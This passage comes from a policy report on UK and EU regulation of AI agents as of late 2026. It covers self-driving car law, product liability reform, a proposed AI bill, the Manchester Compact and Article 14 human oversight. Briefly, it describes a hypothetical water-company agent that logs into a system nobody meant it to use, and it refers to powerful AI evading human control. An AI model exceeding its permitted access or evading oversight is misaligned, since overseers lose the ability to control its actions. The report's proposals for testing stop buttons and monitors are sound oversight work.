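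The Act also creates inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents, much as air and rail accident investigators do. Establishing blame is "no part" of their purpose. They can investigate events that could have caused damage but did not, which the proposed powers over AI agents in essential services may not cover. They can order people not to disturb evidence and require the police to let them interview a witness first, even if that witness is a suspect.

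An engineer may speak more freely to an inspector who isn't looking for someone to prosecute. But an inspector's report may include findings from which readers can infer blame. The Act leaves the question of whether a court can use the report to later regulations, so a careful engineer would want to see those regulations before saying much.

### Progress by December 2026

A few parts of the Act already apply. Since January 2026, tampering with a vehicle has included tampering with its self-driving software. In July the government laid regulations on marketing terms, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. The marketing rules should help with oversight, because someone who wrongly believes a car is self-driving may stop watching the road.

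The government can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement of safety principles. It published a draft for consultation on 17 June, and the consultation closed on 9 September. The draft has ten principles, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and Lewis Silkin's 2026 article of the same name lists cyber resilience and explainability among them. Ministers also have to write regulations on authorisation and operator licensing.

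Passenger services can begin earlier because the permit scheme opened on 15 May. A company that wants to carry passengers without a safety driver needs three approvals: an order exempting the vehicle from rules such as the ban on leaving it unattended, a listing as self-driving under a 2018 Act, and a passenger permit from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency. For a taxi-like service in London, the agency also needs consent from Transport for London (TfL). If TfL doesn't respond within six weeks, the law treats it as having consented.

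Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September under a different licensing arrangement. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that TfL licensed their cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel and remains legally responsible while the software drives. At that time, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. TfL's approval covers up to 15 cars for a year. *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 1 November that the rides still had drivers. These drivers have much the same job as the one in Tempe, and it may get harder as the software improves and they have less to do.

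The London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets (*Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026). It also heard no convincing plan for protecting a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill. The committee wants the government to give TfL the power to grant permits. In June, four months before the report, Connick (2026) had told the committee on behalf of the Department for Transport that a national body applies safety standards consistently and that there were no plans to change the roles (*Automated passenger services permitting in London*).

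The department's argument is good when applied to the software, which should meet the same standard in Leeds as in London, but weaker when applied to congestion and kerb space, which vary from street to street. TfL can already refuse consent, but the committee also wants it to be able to withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes. Once a service is running, those powers would matter more than the power to refuse consent.

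### What remote staff can do

In a trial in Britain, someone must be ready to take control, and the UK government's *Automated passenger service permits* says this person may be outside the vehicle. In a pilot, by contrast, no safety driver may control or monitor the vehicle, and remote help with the driving must be "limited to advice only", according to the Department for Transport. If a robotaxi stops behind a broken-down van, for example, a remote worker might confirm that it can go round, but the car must still steer itself and decide when it is safe to move.

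A remote worker would usually be too late to prevent a crash. If the video arrives half a second late and the worker needs five seconds to understand the scene, a car at 30mph will travel about 74 metres in that time. The department wants evidence about connection quality and what the car does if the connection fails. Operators also have to manage fatigue and assess the risk of each job, including whether a worker could override a car's safety systems.

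The department's published requirements for operators don't say how many cars one worker may assist. If a fleet of 100 cars had two remote workers, and each car needed 90 seconds of advice every two hours, the workers would be busy about 60% of the time. But if a power cut disabled the traffic lights and 60 cars needed help at once, the last would wait about 45 minutes. In December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at unlit junctions during a power cut in San Francisco. Waymo said a surge in requests to its remote staff had contributed to the delays.

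Each of those 60 cars might be safe while it waits, but together they could block an ambulance. Operators will have to plan for this, and the problem may not appear in a pilot with a few cars.

### How far the model fits software agents

The transition demand is probably the easiest part of the Act to copy for other AI agents. A shop's refund agent could pass a difficult case to staff before the customer's deadline, give them a realistic time to reply, and leave the claim open if nobody does. Waiting is often easier for software than for a car, because an email can stay unsent all weekend, but it is much harder for an agent halfway through selling bonds in a falling market.

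The Act's safety standard is harder to transfer to personal agents. Driving is a bounded task with a Highway Code, a licence test and decades of court decisions about what a careful driver does. A personal agent such as Meta's Muse does many different jobs, and nobody has defined careful and competent performance across all of them. A regulator could more easily set such a standard for an agent with one job, such as preparing small debt claims.

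A car is also a physical product with a number plate. Police can stop it, and inspectors can order people not to interfere with it. A software agent may run as many copies on servers abroad, and its supplier can replace the underlying model overnight. Companies in the vehicle pilots must tell the regulator about certain software changes before making them, but a British company that uses a foreign supplier's agent may not even be told when the agent changes.

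The largest difference between self-driving cars and most software agents is that the cars must be authorised. The user-in-charge's immunity for mistakes they couldn't have prevented makes sense because the government will have tested the vehicle and a named company will have accepted responsibility for it. Most software agents reach the public without either step. If their users had similar immunity, a business could deploy an untested agent and avoid the consequences.

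Regulators could still borrow the Act's definition of autonomy without creating an authorisation scheme. They could ask a company whether anyone is monitoring its agent with a view to immediate intervention. A bank whose staff look at a dashboard twice a day, for example, would have to answer no. It would then have to treat the agent as unsupervised and show that the agent can cope safely when nobody responds.

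## Proposals for liability reform, an AI bill and an international agreement

The Automated Vehicles Act makes a named company responsible for each self-driving vehicle the government authorises. No UK law does this for most other AI agents. Three proposals under discussion in December 2026 would partly address this. A reform of product liability would help people claim compensation after an agent has harmed them, while a general AI bill and an international agreement called the Manchester Compact are meant to prevent such harm.

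### Product liability for software and AI

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 allows people to claim compensation from the producer of a defective product for injury and some damage to private property, without proving that the producer was careless. But Pinsent Masons notes that the Act applies to physical products, so an AI agent supplied over the internet probably falls outside it.

The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, wants to change this. Its consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027, according to the project's web page, *Product liability*. The provisional proposals would treat software and AI systems as products however a company delivers them. People could claim for destroyed or corrupted data, and for damage to property used for both work and private life. Online marketplaces and producers' UK representatives could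 also be liable, which would help claimants whose agent comes from abroad.

The Commission proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect in cases of "exceptional evidential difficulties". The court would assume that the product was defective unless the producer proved otherwise. The Commission also proposes a way of sharing risk between the parties in such cases.

### A claim after a freezing weekend

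Suppose a housing association uses an AI agent to run the heating in 600 flats and tells it to cut energy bills. One freezing Saturday, the agent detects that a tenant hasn't used their door fob for three days, classes the flat as empty and turns off the heating. The tenant is in bed with flu. By Sunday evening they are in hospital with hypothermia, and a burst pipe has ruined £6,000 worth of their belongings.

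Landlords have separate duties to keep heating working. The tenant could also sue the association for negligence or, under the proposals, bring a product liability claim against the software firm that supplied the agent.

| | Product liability claim against the software firm | Negligence claim against the housing association |
|---|---|---|
| What the tenant must prove | The agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and this caused the harm | The association owed the tenant a duty of care and didn't take reasonable care, and this caused the harm |
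| Whether the company's care matters | Mostly not, though some defences remain | Yes, it is the main question |
| Useful evidence | How the agent treats flats that seem empty in cold weather | Who was watching the agent that weekend, and whether they could turn the heating back on |
| A likely defence | Nobody could have discovered the defect when the firm supplied the agent | The association chose a reputable supplier and followed its instructions |

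In the negligence claim, the association might show that it had tested the agent, set up an emergency phone line and had someone check the system every morning. If the court considered that reasonable, the tenant would lose. The product liability claim avoids this problem because the tenant doesn't have to show that anyone at the software firm made a mistake.

The tenant still has to prove a defect, which is harder for software that makes choices. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University points out that AI products exhibit "behavior", whereas a traditional product has a fixed condition (abstract reproduced in *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Fault-based law can hold people and companies to a standard of behaviour, but product liability has no such standard for products. If the agent wrongly turns off the heating once in 20,000 decisions and gets the rest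 right, a court might have to ask whether a good caretaker would have done better, which is close to the question in a negligence claim.

The tenant could avoid that comparison by criticising the agent's design. A few lines of ordinary code could have stopped any flat from falling below 14°C, and the system could have alerted staff before the agent turned off someone's heating in freezing weather. The software firm is much better placed than the association to build such controls, and would have a reason to build them if it had to pay for harm caused by leaving them out.

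If the firm had replaced the agent's model on Monday and deleted its records, the presumption could require it to prove that the old version was safe enough. This would give the firm a strong reason to keep its records. How often claimants could use the presumption depends on what counts as "exceptional". Software firms can argue that it shouldn't cover every case involving a language model, because they would then start most cases at a disadvantage. Claimants can reply that most of them will never be able to explain why a model did something.

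The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) notes that courts currently assess whether a product was defective at the time the producer supplied it, but an update can make an agent dangerous later. The Commission proposes restarting the time limit for claims after a producer substantially modifies a product, and extending it to 25 years for harm that takes a long time to appear.

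None of the listed proposals covers purely financial losses, so they wouldn't settle who pays when a personal agent books the wrong flight. For such losses, claimants would still have to rely on contract law or parts of the common law, such as professional negligence and negligent misstatement. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce examined how these apply to AI in a draft statement, described in SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*.

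### Support for the reform and its next steps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee supports stronger liability in general. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains that EU member states have until December 2026 to apply a new liability directive that covers software and AI, and Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* adds that the directive uses rebuttable presumptions to help consumers prove their cases. British providers that sell in the EU will therefore face similar rules whatever the UK decides.

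Companies have until January to respond to the Law Commission. A small software firm could reasonably object that it would be liable for a model it didn't build and can't inspect, and that insurance might cost more than it earns from the product. The think tank IPPR is concerned instead that UK court procedure thwarts people who try to sue technology companies (*Empowering people to hold tech accountable*). A new right would do little for the tenant if bringing the claim cost more than it was worth.

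The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. The October Budget made a related promise, in one bullet point of a 166-page document, to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*).

### The call for an AI bill

On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers from several parties, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions. The committee found the existing law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. People often don't know that AI has affected them, so they can't complain. The committee also objected that large developers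 can pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less able to find and prevent the risks.

Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the bill would sort AI systems by risk and require prior approval for those that pose a high risk to human rights. Every company in the supply chain of a high-risk system would have to carry out due diligence suited to its role. The regulator could take systems off the market. The bill would ban some uses outright, such as inferring people's emotions. It would also ban very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control.

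The committee counts shopping and simple administrative tasks as examples of low-risk uses. That is reasonable for a chatbot that suggests a present, but not for an agent that can read its user's email and spend from a saved card. A bill that classified agents by task alone would put both in the same category. An agent's level of access, and whether anyone can undo its actions, would be a better guide to the risk.

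In the King's Speech of July 2024, Labour promised legislation on the most powerful AI models. A witness later told MPs and peers, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". A bill that narrow might not have covered the heating agent. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a broader bill that would create an AI Authority to monitor how well the regulatory framework works (Holmes (2025), in *AI Regulation Report 2*). In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a speaker said that the government was legislating across sectors on cyber security but had hesitated over a comparable approach to AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

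### Why ministers want to wait

According to Business Quarter, the government's reply to the human rights committee on 20 November emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later, Burnham indicated to MPs that common international principles should come before a domestic bill. He accepted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, even with its new clause on agents, does not fully address the wider problems of AI. The government has no timetable for a general AI bill.

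Ministers have a reasonable case for seeking an international agreement before legislating. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so a British law might have little influence on how they build them. An international agreement could give companies one set of expectations, and Britain could legislate afterwards without rewriting its own rules.

The argument's weakness is that agents already work in British banks, shops and homes. The UK can require suppliers to provide a working stop button, and to tell their British customers when they replace a model, without the G20's agreement. Meta's talks with the CMA over the terms for Muse also suggest that a foreign company will make changes to launch a product in Britain.

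The government's position has been less settled than its reply suggests. In a September letter to the business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

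### The Manchester Compact

Burnham announced the compact on 30 November, in evidence to the Commons Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other committees. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree it during Britain's presidency in 2027. So far it consists of four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office calls guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
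- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The announcement followed a letter from the AI Security Institute. According to *Burnham* (Self, 2026), the institute is very uncertain but believes AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Companies are already using AI to build their next models, and the institute warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way.

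In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), the Prime Minister said that independent experts might work inside AI companies and that even the leading companies were becoming worried. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, welcomed the principles but pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. Checks are less useful to the public if the company being checked can decide what people read, although some details would help attackers if published.

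The US government may be the hardest to persuade. At the United Nations in September, President Trump said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham called for global standards (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). G20 agreements are also political commitments that no court enforces, so even if all the members signed, each country would still need its own law or regulator to make companies comply.

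Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait until the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027 to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. These details will probably matter more than the principles, which few companies would openly reject.

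### Making "humans must remain in control" checkable

Burnham's central principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Nearly every system would meet this principle if control only meant that someone could cut the power to the data centre, while even ordinary trading algorithms would fail if a person had to approve every action. The compact needs a definition between these two, with results that an outsider can measure.

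For an AI agent, the company could name the people who can stop it and the longest time stopping it may take. A one-minute limit would be fine for the heating agent but far too long for an agent selling bonds. An inspector would then try to stop the agent at random moments, including halfway through a task. If it stopped in time in all 299 trials, the inspector could be 95% confident that it would fail to do so less than 1% of the time in similar conditions. A company running 2,000 agents with a failure rate just under 1% could still have nearly 20 that failed to stop in time, so the standard would have to be higher for dangerous work.

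A stop button is useful only if someone knows when to press it, so the inspector could plant 100 dangerous actions among the agent's normal ones and count how many the company's staff and monitoring software caught in time. The compact could require companies to publish both results, along with the test conditions. It would also need to specify whether an automated monitor counts as human control. A monitor could reasonably count if people set its limits, test it regularly and can overrule it.

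"AI does what we want" is harder to test, because people want different things. The heating agent saved energy, as the housing association asked. A testable version would require a written list of things the agent must never do, such as leaving an occupied flat without heat, and tests of whether it ever does them.

Burnham's greatest concern is AI that improves itself, where stopping one agent may not be enough. Suppose a company's AI proposes 4,000 changes a week to the next model, and staff approve them all after reading only 200. They would understand at most 5% of the changes they approved. An inspector could compare the record of changes with the record of reviews, and ask staff to explain a random sample of the changes. If they can't, the company has lost much of its control over the changes, even though it still has the authority to decide on them.

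### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU has already turned a similar principle into law, at least on paper. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its context and its degree of autonomy. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

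- understand its abilities and limits, and spot when it isn't working properly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Deployers must also monitor the system, generally keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Together the two articles cover most of what an overseer needs, but they do not specify how much time a person should have for each decision. The ICO's draft criteria also leave this out.

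These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices that already have their own safety rules.

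Article 14 fits some agents well, but many fall outside it because the Act defines high risk mainly by what a system is for.

| What the agent does | Is it likely to be high-risk under the EU Act? |
|---|---|
| Screens job applicants | Yes |
| Refuses refunds for a shop | No |
| Books flights for its user | No |
| Sells bonds for an investment firm | No |
| Proposes repayment plans for credit card debts | Unclear, because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness but not collecting their debts |
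| Plans maintenance for a water company's pumps | Probably not, unless the provider intends it to be a safety component |

A law based on intended purpose may not require human oversight of an agent until the agent has gone beyond that purpose. The water company's agent is the clearest example. Its provider intended it to order parts and book engineers, but it became dangerous when it logged in to a system nobody had meant it to use.

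The wording of Article 14 also suits systems that produce an output for someone to consider. A recruiter can disregard a score but can't reverse a message that an applicant has already read. The stop button is more useful for agents, particularly because the system must halt in a safe state, which for the heating agent would mean leaving the heating on.

### General law or sector law

The best argument for a general law is that existing regulators have no power over some of the most important companies. Computer Weekly reported that Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission have powers over the use and deployment of AI but can't approve or refuse new AI products. The business committee found that ministers have no statutory power to get access to models or halt their release, and the AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of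 the human rights committee, compared AI to medicines, which have their own regulator even though other laws apply to them.

A general law could set providers' duties once, so that deployers do not each have to negotiate them. The housing association, the water company and the bank all need logs, a working stop button and notice of changes to the model. At present each has to ask for these in a contract, and a small customer has little power to insist.

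An AI bill could also supply a common definition of oversight. The CMA's advice uses "human in the loop" for someone who reviews conversations afterwards. Such a review would not count as meaningful human involvement under the ICO's draft guidance. A retailer whose agent handles both refunds and credit applications could comply with one regulator's rule and wrongly assume it had met the other's.

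Supporters of sector law can point to the detail that good oversight requires. Trading firms must get alerts within five seconds, Garfield can't propose case law, and self-driving cars must cope with a user who has fallen asleep. It is hard to imagine one statute or one new regulator producing all three rules. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined AI governance and concluded that the sectoral approach was right, according to its *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

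Existing regulators can also move quickly. The CMA published advice on agents in March 2026 and the FCA published its expectations in November, while the EU was postponing duties it had agreed in 2024. But advice is much quicker to produce than binding rules. Most of the Automated Vehicles Act, passed in 2024, won't apply until late 2027, and the ICO's code on automated decisions is still to come. The Treasury Committee accused the financial authorities of waiting to see what happens.

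Flexibility is a better argument, because a statute can lock in a bad definition for years. The human rights committee describes agents as "small, specialised pieces of software", which hardly fits an agent like Muse that is built to do many different jobs. If Parliament had put those words into an Act, providers of the most capable agents could have argued that the Act didn't apply to them.

The two sides are closer on this point than they appear, since the committee wants broad principles in the statute and the detail in codes that regulators can update. They differ more over whether providers should have legal duties of their own, and whether anyone should be able to stop a product before it harms people. The evidence favours a general law on the first question, because expertise doesn't help a sector regulator that has no power over the company that built the agent. The second question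 is harder, because the SRA took eight months to approve one law firm, and requiring approval for every agent would overwhelm any regulator. A power to halt dangerous products, with prior approval only for a short list of uses, would be more practical, but someone would still have to decide which uses to list.
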